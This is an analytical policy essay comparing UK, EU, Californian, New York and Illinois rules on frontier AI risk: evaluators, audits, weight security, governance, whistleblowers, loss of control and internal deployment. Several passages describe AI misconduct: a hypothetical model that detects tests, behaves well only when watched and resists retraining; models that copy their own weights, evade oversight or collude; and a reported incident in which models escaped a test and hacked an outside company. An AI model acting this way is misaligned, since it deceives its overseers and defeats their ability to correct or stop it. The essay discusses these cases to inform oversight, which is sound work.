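The Code is looser than the British paper on timing. A signatory runs lighter tests, which need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its framework. These might be dates, amounts of training computation or stages of development. It must carry out the full assessment before putting a model on the market and again when something material changes. Its report to the AI Office must contain all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to check the company's scoring and may find, for example, that a model "failed" a task because the testing software crashed.

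SB 53 has no comparable standard. The closest provision in AGORA's copy of the statute is the first of the ten framework topics, which requires a developer only to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The statute does not distinguish a twenty-question quiz from a month of expert red teaming, as long as the framework honestly describes what the company does.

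### What an outside evaluator needs

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. In 2023 the UK Government recommended that companies let independent experts test models too, especially before release, when a bad result can still prevent an irreversible decision. Among the most practical parts of its paper is the explanation of what those experts would need from the company.

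The guidance advised companies to let evaluators fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples. If the weights leak or the company publishes them, anyone can do the same, so an evaluator who cannot fine-tune will underestimate the danger. Evaluators should also get a version without safeguards, because some users will find ways around them. Access to a "model family", a set of models that differ only in size or one other respect, would let evaluators forecast how the next model will perform.

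Giving evaluators this access makes the model's weights easier to steal. The paper suggests that evaluators work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's own machines, unless they can protect a copy properly. It also mentions identity checks and watermarked copies, and, for tests that touch on national security, a secure room and officials with clearance.

The EU Code's provisions for evaluators cover much of the same ground:

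| What the evaluator gets | UK paper 2023 | EU Code 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sufficient, and more for riskier or more complex models | Enough for the risk and method, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most |
| Model without safeguards | Yes, where possible | The version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, done securely | Only as an example of an elicitation technique |
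| Other technical access | Model families and internal metrics | The model's internal signals and reasoning, as appropriate, but not model families |
| Parts of the deployed system | All of them, where possible | The system prompt, and tools that match expected use |
| Computing power | Infrastructure for fine-tuning | An adequate budget, including for repeated runs |
| Publication of findings | Yes, with some restrictions | Yes, and after release the company can normally delay it by at most 30 business days |

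The companies promised almost none of this at Seoul. AGORA's copy includes external red teaming in the list of best practices, and paragraph I mentions independent evaluators and home governments among the possible sources of evidence, "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII has companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing their risks and frameworks, so a company that involved no outsiders could meet it by saying so.

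### Europe's independence rule and its exemptions

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code generally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to testing by their own teams. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code does not specify what share of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before it counts as financial dependence, which could quickly become a practical problem in a field with few large customers.

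The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which may be one already on the market when the Code came out. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, have no known feature that would materially increase the risk, and score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that add no material risk. This exemption is sensible for a small or cheap model, but a company's new flagship should rarely qualify, since companies release flagships because they score higher.

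The second exemption is easier to abuse. It applies if the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. The company may then proceed without them, but must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, that would mean adding more than 13 points. The Code lists the qualifications an evaluator needs, but the company judges the applicants. The main safeguard is that it must justify the absence of evaluators in its report to the AI Office.

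Under Measure 3.5, outside testing continues after release. Unless the similarly-safe exemption applies, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where it exists. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train its models on their tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data and giving notice through the company's disclosure procedure. The British paper recommended letting evaluators share their results but did not include protection from retaliation.

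### California's duty to disclose, and Washington's confidential tests

SB 53 requires large developers to make only two disclosures about outside evaluation. Their framework must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations, and their report on each model must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". In AGORA's copy, neither provision requires developers to use third-party evaluators. A report stating that no third party took part would apparently comply, unless the developer's own framework had promised otherwise.

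One small provision helps evaluators. Giving a third party access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can hand over a model for outside testing without publishing the report that a release would require.

The federal government has also taken on some outside testing. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is close to the EU Code's 20 business days. The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential, so it is harder to establish whether government testers get unsafeguarded versions or enough computing power. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*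 (2026) urged the president to release the framework. Officials with security clearance may be the best people to test whether a model can help with weapons, and it is easy to defend keeping the tests themselves secret. It is much harder to defend keeping the procedure secret, because outsiders then cannot tell whether a review is thorough or a formality.

### The return of outside checks as audits

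An evaluator tests the model and might report that it can break into a certain kind of network, while an auditor examines the company and reports whether it did what the law or its own framework required. The British paper gave advice on evaluators and also recommended ways for outsiders to verify that a company was carrying out its policy as intended, such as independent audits. The American measures of 2026 mostly rely on audits.

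Illinois has gone furthest. SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. The act also covers auditors' access and the retention of audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which summarises the bill as the legislature passed it. Cooley (2026) suggests that the law may begin a new phase of AI regulation that requires verification as well as disclosure.

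The central phrase is "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Compliance includes following the company's own framework. The audit therefore fills a gap in the Californian model, where the Attorney General can penalise a developer for breaking its framework but has no routine way of learning of a breach. Suppose the developer in the example has promised to test every model for hacking and, if the result is above 40 percent, to limit the strongest functions to vetted customers. An auditor can check whether the test took place, whether the right people saw the result, and whether the company vetted the customers.

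But the auditor need not ask whether 40 percent was a sensible tier or whether the test was any good, so a company with a vague framework would have an easy audit. An annual compliance audit therefore complements independent testing of the model but cannot replace it. Illinois developers must also summarise the involvement of third-party evaluators when they release a model, a requirement with the same weakness as its Californian equivalent.

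California has regulated the auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit in the state without registering, from 1 January 2029. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for compliance with state law. An auditor may not:

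- take a job in which a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity
- review its own earlier work
- assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state gives credentials to "independent verification organizations".

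CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that companies should not "grade" their "own homework". But neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, so developers can still assess themselves. The main incentive to buy one is that it can help reduce legal liability for harm. The definition of a covered audit also appears to exclude evaluators who only test a model's capabilities, so the independence rules may not apply to the kind of outside check that the British paper described most fully.

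On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. This would go well beyond an annual audit, because someone on site could see a decision while the company was still making it, instead of reviewing records of it later.

The White House followed with a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its subject as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers" that each company agreed to:

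1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls are working
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The accord is a pledge on the scale of force used here. It is more specific about audits than the Seoul commitments, under which a company needed only to explain whether outsiders were involved. The third layer is a notable step for Meta, which has not signed the EU Code. The promise is still thin, because the four layers include no minimum access for the auditor, no audit frequency and no duty to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints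 a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet and agree on standards. Trump described it as a way for the industry to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

### Security of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. The safeguards a developer relies on when it accepts a risk therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

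The UK Government's 2023 paper treats security mostly as ordinary good practice applied to AI. Its eight groups of practices include checking suppliers, knowing which assets need protection, logging what goes into a system, planning for incidents and screening staff. It lists model weights as one asset among many, alongside training data and prompts. The paper advises companies to model the threats they face but does not specify how strong an attacker they should be able to stop. It also advises that some models may need stronger security before a company uses them even internally, because possessing such a model is dangerous if someone can steal it.

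At Seoul, the companies made narrower security commitments, promising "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" and investment in safeguards against insiders. The text does not define "robust", so a reader cannot tell from it alone whether a company kept the promise.

The EU Code requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The European Commission's text defines non-state external threats as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target.

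The Code's defined minimum, ten people with six months and €1 million, describes a capable criminal group. The budget comes to about €16,700 per person per month, enough for good salaries and little else. An intelligence service could spend far more and might already have someone inside the company. The Code covers such services only if the company counts them among "other expected threat actors", a judgement that must take into account the model's current and expected capabilities. For the most dangerous models, that judgement matters more than the defined minimum.

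The Code's definition of an insider includes disgruntled employees, spies, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. Appendix 4 lists measures against all these threats. The company keeps a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypts them in storage and transit, reviews who has access at least every six months, runs models in isolated environments, and checks the background of staff who might reach the weights. It may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution to the AI Office. Several of these measures reach the third level of specificity, since two readers could easily agree on, for example, whether a company had reviewed its access list in the past six months.

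The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exemption will cover more models as openly available ones improve, so a developer will have to keep checking which of its models are exempt.

SB 53 requires large developers to address weight security in their frameworks. AGORA's copy of the statute refers to "cybersecurity practices" that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law does not specify which attackers developers must guard against, which measures they must use or how much protection they must provide. Developers can also redact details from the published framework to protect their cybersecurity, though they must keep the unredacted version for five years. Allowing redactions is reasonable, but it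 may leave outsiders able to judge very little. As with thresholds, if a company promised in its framework to withstand the attacker described in the EU Code, that promise would also bind it in California.

### Responsibility inside the company

A framework can fail if the person who should stop a release also has a sales target. The UK Government put most weight on internal checks and balances, dividing roles among different people so that nobody judges the risks of their own product alone. It suggested that a board might sign off the scaling policy and that a company might name the person accountable for each key decision. At Seoul the companies kept the general idea in one sentence, promising to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" (paragraph VI of AGORA's copy), but they did not separate any of the roles or mention the board.

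In the EU Code, Commitment 8 divides the work into four responsibilities, and the European Commission's text describes an arrangement that counts as compliance where it is appropriate to the model's risks:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What that person or body does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, or another independent body | Supervises how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | The head of research or of product | Manages the risks that their own work creates |
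| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Assesses risks and checks on the owners |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit | Tells the board whether the system is adequate |

The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk. This turns the British advice on separate roles into a rule that outsiders can check against an organisation chart. Smaller companies may use a simpler arrangement. The board must also oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety testers may compete for the same machines as the teams that train the next model.

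The Code requires the framework to have only the approvals set out in the company's own procedures, which need not include board sign-off. The British suggestion of 2023 was not binding, but it was more demanding than the European text on this single point.

SB 53's provision is much shorter and requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out the rest of its framework. A company could apparently comply by describing a single safety manager who reports to the head of product. The White House accord is only a pledge, but it is more specific because its fourth layer calls for an independent board committee.

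### Employees who report problems

SB 53 protects whistleblowers more strongly than the EU Code does. Neither the British paper's list of accountability practices nor the Seoul commitments mention employees who report problems. The Code includes a policy against retaliation only as an example of a healthy "risk culture", along with other indicators such as an anonymous survey that finds staff comfortable raising concerns. The European Commission's text leaves binding protection to the EU's separate directive on whistleblowers.

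SB 53 gives employees rights they can enforce in court. According to AGORA's copy, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for making certain reports, or use a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the frontier AI law has been violated. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but the law does not list journalists.

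An employee who sues has to show only that, more likely than not, the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform officers and directors every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses. California's SB 53 already contains all three features, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as an advance by Illinois over California. The firm also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

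The main limit of the Californian protection is that it applies only to covered employees, defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester on the hacking team clearly qualifies. A training-software engineer who notices that a colleague has altered a test result may not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If most of a company's staff build models, many of the people likely to see a problem first could be outside the definition.

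## Which risks must be covered, and how loss of control entered the list

Thresholds, tests and audits apply only to the risks that a text covers. California's protection for whistleblowers also depends partly on what "catastrophic risk" means. Between 2023 and 2025, the wording on risks narrowed. British officials asked companies to consider every plausible and consequential risk. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess and adds a process for finding others, while SB 53 covers only disasters above a fixed size. Loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, appears in all three, but under different conditions.

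### Open wording in 2023 and 2024

The UK Government recommended risk assessments that try to cover "all plausible and consequential risks", including unlikely ones that would do severe harm. This scope is so broad that a company following the advice would assess biased hiring recommendations as well as biological weapons, and would decide for itself how much effort each deserved.

The paper was more specific about which dangerous capabilities to test for. It gave hacking, deception, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons as examples. It did not mention nuclear weapons, which the EU Code and SB 53 both include, though officials said the list was open-ended.

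The paper also mentions "loss of control" as one of three kinds of frontier risk, alongside misuse and harms to society, but does not define it. For testing, officials used the term "controllability issues" for unwanted propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. But the paper's only example is a capability, autonomous replication and adaptation, which means the model could copy itself to other computers and run there.

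A developer tests the capability by giving the model a server and telling it to copy itself, and tests the propensity by giving it an unrelated task and watching whether it tries to copy itself. Neither test requires anyone to have been harmed, and the paper's definition does not mention harm.

At Seoul in May 2024, the companies promised frameworks for "severe risks" but did not name any, so a company could meet that commitment by publishing a framework that covered only cyberattacks.

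Governments were more specific a day later. According to the UK government, 27 countries and the European Union recognised two capabilities that could pose severe risks in the ministerial statement that closed the summit. One was the ability to meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability "to evade human oversight", for example through manipulation and deception or autonomous replication. The United States signed the statement. China attended the summit but is not on the list of signatories.

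The ministers committed their governments to work with companies on safeguards, but they could not add to a text the companies had already agreed to. As a result, loss of control was on an international list of severe risks in 2024 that developers had not signed.

### The EU Code's four risks and its open process

The European Commission's final Code specifies four systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious actors to obtain
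- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions

A signatory must identify all four risks for any model the chapter covers, even if it thinks one of them is far-fetched. It must then develop scenarios for each risk, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

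The company also compiles a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on a model. These conditions leave the company a lot of discretion. It could list discrimination and then exclude it as not specific to advanced capabilities, because much weaker models pose the same risk, but it cannot exclude loss of control this way.

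The Code defines loss of control broadly. Its wording is "direct, modify, or shut down", so losing any one of these abilities is enough. A model that follows instructions but that engineers cannot retrain would meet the definition. Because the definition includes the word "reliably", it also covers partial failures, such as an off switch that works only nine times in ten.

The Code lists ways in which such a risk may emerge, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and the autonomous improvement of AI systems. A separate appendix on the sources of systemic risk keeps capabilities and propensities apart, which the British example did not. The entries most relevant to loss of control are these:

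| What a model can do | What a model tends to do |
|---|---|
| Operate autonomously | Depart from human intent or human values |
| Plan and strategise over long periods | Use its capabilities in harmful ways |
| Reason about itself, including whether someone is evaluating it | Act without reasonable regard to the law |
| Evade human oversight | Pursue goals, harmfully resist changes to its goals, or seek power |
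| Replicate or improve itself, or modify the environment it runs in | Collude with other AI models or systems |
| Automate AI research and development | |

The appendix also covers a model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and how closely people supervise it. These matter because the same tendency is more dangerous in a model that can reach the internet than in one confined to a single machine.

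### How the list shrank from six risks to four

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six risks, according to DLA Piper (2024): offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the draft described loss of control only as an inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI.

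The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reduced the six risks to five by merging automated AI research into a category called "loss of human oversight". The drafters were concerned that models could greatly accelerate AI research and lead to unpredictable new models. They also added a condition that an inability to oversee and control a model counted only if the model might "as a result pose threats to public safety" or bring about another systemic risk. The final definition drops this condition and names the three abilities that humans might lose.

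The third draft, in March 2025, removed illegal discrimination from the fixed list, which left the present four risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), pointing out that the AI Act's own definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and that its recitals mention bias and privacy. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published, civil society groups warned that if a provider had not selected an optional risk, it could argue that it owed no information about that risk to European companies building on its model.

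The final Code partly addresses these objections. The third draft had offered such risks for "potential consideration", but signatories to the final Code must draw on them when compiling their lists of risks. Discrimination did not return to the fixed list, however, so whether a company assesses it in full still depends on its own analysis.

The drafters also changed "resistance to goal modification" in the second draft's list of propensities to "harmful resistance to goal modification" in the final list. They did not add "harmful" to the definition of loss of control, which still mentions resistance to goal modification as a possible origin of the risk.

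### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has no open process for finding further risks. Its framework and reporting duties concern "catastrophic risk", and the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has several parts that must all be present:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment of it, would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
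3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model does at least one of the things on a short list.

The list has three lettered items. The first is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The second item combines cyberattacks with other crimes, so the list can also be counted as four routes to a catastrophic risk.

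Under the statute's wording, the limits of 50 people and $1 billion apply to every item on the list, including evading control. Wharton's *SB 53* and the Future of Privacy Forum instead present those limits as one of four alternatives, alongside weapons, autonomous crime and evading control. On that reading, any foreseeable risk of a model evading control would count as catastrophic, however little damage it could do.

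California's definition is narrower than the EU Code's, though industry representatives complained that it was too broad, according to Wharton. The Code covers models that make cyberattacks much easier for human criminals. California counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a gang that directs each step of the model's work would probably fall outside the definition. The definition also omits political manipulation, although fraud committed autonomously could qualify as theft.

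The "single incident" condition narrows the definition further. If a model's faults seriously injured 40 people in each of ten incidents, 400 people would be hurt, but no incident would reach the limit. The limit is also based on the size of a disaster rather than on expected harm. Suppose one model is certain to cause $200 million in damage, and another has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion. The first model's expected damage is ten times higher ($200 million against $20 million), but only the second could pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

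The legislature also excluded three sources of risk: information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under the first exclusion, a model that only repeats what is in a chemistry textbook does not count as a catastrophic risk.

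An earlier version of SB 53 set a higher casualty threshold of more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that this version also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That is much harder to establish than a foreseeable and material risk.

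The amended RAISE Act replaced all this with California's definition, almost word for word. The New York State Senate's text also excludes falls in share prices from property damage, so stock market losses after an incident cannot push the total over $1 billion. In their findings, California's lawmakers named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns, while New York's version of the same sentence mentions only catastrophic risks in general. This should make little practical difference, because New York's operative definition also includes evading control.

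Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 315 as "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same numerical limits and the same three items. A developer can therefore use one assessment of catastrophic risk for all three states, but any gap in California's definition now exists in the other two.

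### A model that resists modification and harms no one

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A developer finds that its new model helps too readily with certain requests and retrains it to refuse them. The model then refuses in tests, but records of its reasoning show that it detects the tests and still helps whenever it infers that it is not being monitored. Three more rounds of retraining fail to change this. The model remains inside the company and has harmed no one.

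| Text | Relevant wording | Is the case covered? |
|---|---|---|
| UK paper 2023 | Propensities that neither users nor developers want | Yes, as something a company may test for |
| Seoul companies' commitments 2024 | "Severe risks", with none named | Only if the company's own framework includes it |
| Seoul ministers' statement 2024 | Capability to evade human oversight | Yes, but it places no duty on the developer |
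| EU Code, second draft | Inability to oversee and control, with a possible threat to public safety or another systemic risk | Only with that further link |
| EU Code 2025 | Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, the company must assess it |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Evading control, with a foreseeable and material risk of disaster | Only if a disaster above the limits is foreseeable |
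| RAISE Act, first version | Critical harm as a probable consequence | Almost certainly not |

A signatory could make two arguments for leaving this case out of the EU assessment, but neither is strong enough. The list of propensities covers only "harmful" resistance, and a recital tells signatories to resolve doubts about the risk lists by looking at the probability and severity of harm. However, the engineers have lost the ability to modify the model, the definition of loss of control includes losing that ability, and a risk concerns harm that may still happen. Severity and probability matter more at the next stage, when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable.

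At that stage the Code is weaker than its definition suggests, because a company must base its risk tiers on capabilities, while adding propensities is optional. Suppose a signatory's loss-of-control tier covers models that can copy themselves to an outside server in at least three of ten attempts. The resistant model might fail all ten and so fall below the tier, even though it had shown the tendency the tier is meant to guard against. The company would still have to analyse the resistance and justify accepting the risk.

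Under the three state laws, whether a model's resistance to retraining counts as a catastrophic risk depends on what else the model can do. No one needs to have been hurt yet. If the model can also break into corporate networks, its developer could foresee a very costly incident that it would be unable to prevent by retraining. If the model can do little beyond writing poetry, its resistance is outside the definition. SB 53's provisions on models that circumvent oversight during internal use or deceive their developer would not cover that case either, because they also refer back to catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether resisting retraining amounts to "evading control", or whether a court would reserve those words for a model that had escaped.

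The EU approach suits loss of control better than a size limit does. A failed attempt to retrain a weak model warns the developer while the failure can do little harm, and a developer that waits until the same failure could kill 50 people loses that benefit. Without a size limit, though, a law might impose duties over every chatbot that ignores an instruction. The Code deals with that problem by letting the company judge a minor risk acceptable after assessing it, which takes more work but preserves the early warning.

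### The dispute over including loss of control

Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, opposed the four-risk list while the experts were still drafting the Code. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four and the kind of risk that developers can measure. It wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns rather than have to predict the technology years ahead, after algorithms and hardware had changed. It also warned that the list would exclude smaller companies and researchers from developing the technology.

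The warning about smaller companies is the least convincing of these objections, because the chapter applies only to the providers of the largest models and one of its recitals calls for simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms. The other two objections, that loss of control is speculative and that nobody can measure it well, deserve separate answers.

The Code's drafters, whose chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave their reasons for the list in the second draft. They looked for risks that major international frameworks already recognised, that model providers could assess, and that existing work had shown to be at least partly assessable. It was enough that assessment methods "exist or can reasonably be developed", according to the European Commission. The drafters also gave weight to harm that arrives quickly or is hard to reverse, both of which are likely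 if people cannot shut a model down.

Both the second draft and the final Code also invoke the precautionary principle. Where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, signatories are to consider where model development is heading. Hugging Face wanted a list of what companies could measure now, but the drafters also wanted companies to prepare for risks they could not yet measure well. California's legislature reasoned similarly. It found that there was "concern" that advanced systems developed without careful diligence could pose catastrophic risks, including from loss of control.

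Events in 2026 have weakened the charge that loss of control is speculative. OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face itself, before OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53. Little more than a year after the Code's third draft, a developer had failed to reliably direct its own models, one of the three failures in the Code's definition. By September 2026, six leading companies had promised in the White House accord to monitor their models' alignment and keep them from hacking other systems.

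It is only partly right to say, as someone who shares Hugging Face's original view might, that the list would have covered the break-in anyway because it was a cyberattack. A cyber evaluation measures whether a model can break into a network when asked to, but not whether it will attack an outside company when its developer meant it to stay inside a test. However, the break-in does not show that a model could resist retraining or shutdown for long, so the more extreme scenarios remain less certain.

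The objection about measurement has held up better. A model that solves a hacking task has proved that it can, but good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and the model never resists an instruction. The upper end of a 95 percent confidence range for its rate of resistance is then about 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could resist 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

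This difficulty justifies wide safety margins and modest claims about what a clean result means, but it doesn't justify leaving loss of control off the list, since companies would then have no obligation to develop better tests. The Code does require measurable tiers for all four specified risks, but signatories will probably meet that requirement with capabilities they already know how to score, such as self-replication. A model's inclination to use those capabilities against its developer's wishes is harder to score, and the Code lets each company decide whether to include it in its tiers.

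## Use of models inside the company before release

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, and may never release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before the public could use it. Staff may use an unreleased model to write code, review contracts, check security or help train the next model. A rule that takes effect on release does not cover any of this work.

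Internal use also carries different risks from public use. A company's unreleased models are often its most capable. To be useful, they need permissions that customers' chatbots lack, such as access to the company's code, its computing power and sometimes the mechanisms that oversee other models. Pistillo singles out the use of models to design and train their successors, which could speed up progress so much that people can no longer understand, audit or control the result. Loss of control is therefore a particular concern before release, when outsiders can see the least.

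Internal use is a relatively safe way to discover a model's faults, because the users are few and known and the company can switch the model off. If a law required a full pre-release assessment before any employee could try a model, companies might find some problems later, when more people are exposed to them. A good rule has to allow cautious trials without letting a company classify six months of heavy use as a trial.

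### The British paper and the silence at Seoul

In a 2023 paper, the UK Government warned that even developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if the system leaks, is stolen, or "causes harm during internal deployment". The paper gives internal use as an example of small-scale deployment, a stage between further training and public release. On that reading, its advice on what to do before deployment also covers internal use. A company would assess the risks, tell the government if the model had met a threshold, and report again after applying mitigations and assessing the remaining risk.

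Officials also recommended small-scale or reversible deployment before larger deployments, so that a company could notice harm while it was still limited. They thus treated internal use as both a source of risk and a precaution, and suggested that some models might need stronger security before internal use began.

The paper also advises companies to report to the government before training a model. The report would include a high-level description of the model, the computing power and data the company planned to use, and its reasons for thinking the training run posed no unacceptable risk. Officials would therefore know about the model before any employee had used it. The company would update this information at each evaluation checkpoint. None of the later texts requires a company to justify a training run to a government in advance.

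The Seoul commitments of 2024 do not mention internal use. The companies promised to assess risks across a model's life and not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Because the text does not define "deploy", a signatory could count internal use as deployment, as the British paper had done seven months earlier, or decide that a finished model running on the company's own servers is neither in development nor deployed. One critic regretted in May 2024 that the commitments contained nothing on internal deployment, since much of the risk might come from companies using their own models to develop AI.

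The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights and guard against insider threats. Those promises apply during internal use, but they mainly address theft and barely cover harm a model causes while doing work the company gave it.

### "Use" in the EU Code

The European Commission's text of the EU Code defines "use" as use of the model "by the Signatory or other actors", so a measure about using a model also covers the company's own internal use.

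Measure 4.2 is the strongest of these. It allows a signatory to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Because the measure lists use separately, a company cannot comply by keeping an unacceptable model off the market while its engineers keep using it. The corrective steps suit internal use less well, because withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern the market and don't end employees' access. The company would have to add mitigations and reassess the model, or follow the general rule and stop using it.

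Measure 4.2 depends on a company having assessed the risks, but Measure 1.2 lets it delay the full assessment until just before release. Until then, the company runs only the lighter tests at trigger points it chooses. These can include changes in who has access to the model or in its "affordances", roughly its tools and permissions. A careful signatory could test a model when staff outside the research team first get access, and again when the model first gets permission to change the company's code. A less careful one could tie every trigger point to the amount of training computation, and would then not have to test the model when internal use begins. The company must justify its choice of trigger points in its framework, so the AI Office can at least object.

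Under two further measures, companies report internal use to the AI Office after it has begun. Under Measure 7.1, the report on each model describes how the company has used it and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. Under Measure 7.3, the report also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how its more advanced models may differ from current ones. Officials can therefore learn about a model before its release from the report on an earlier one.

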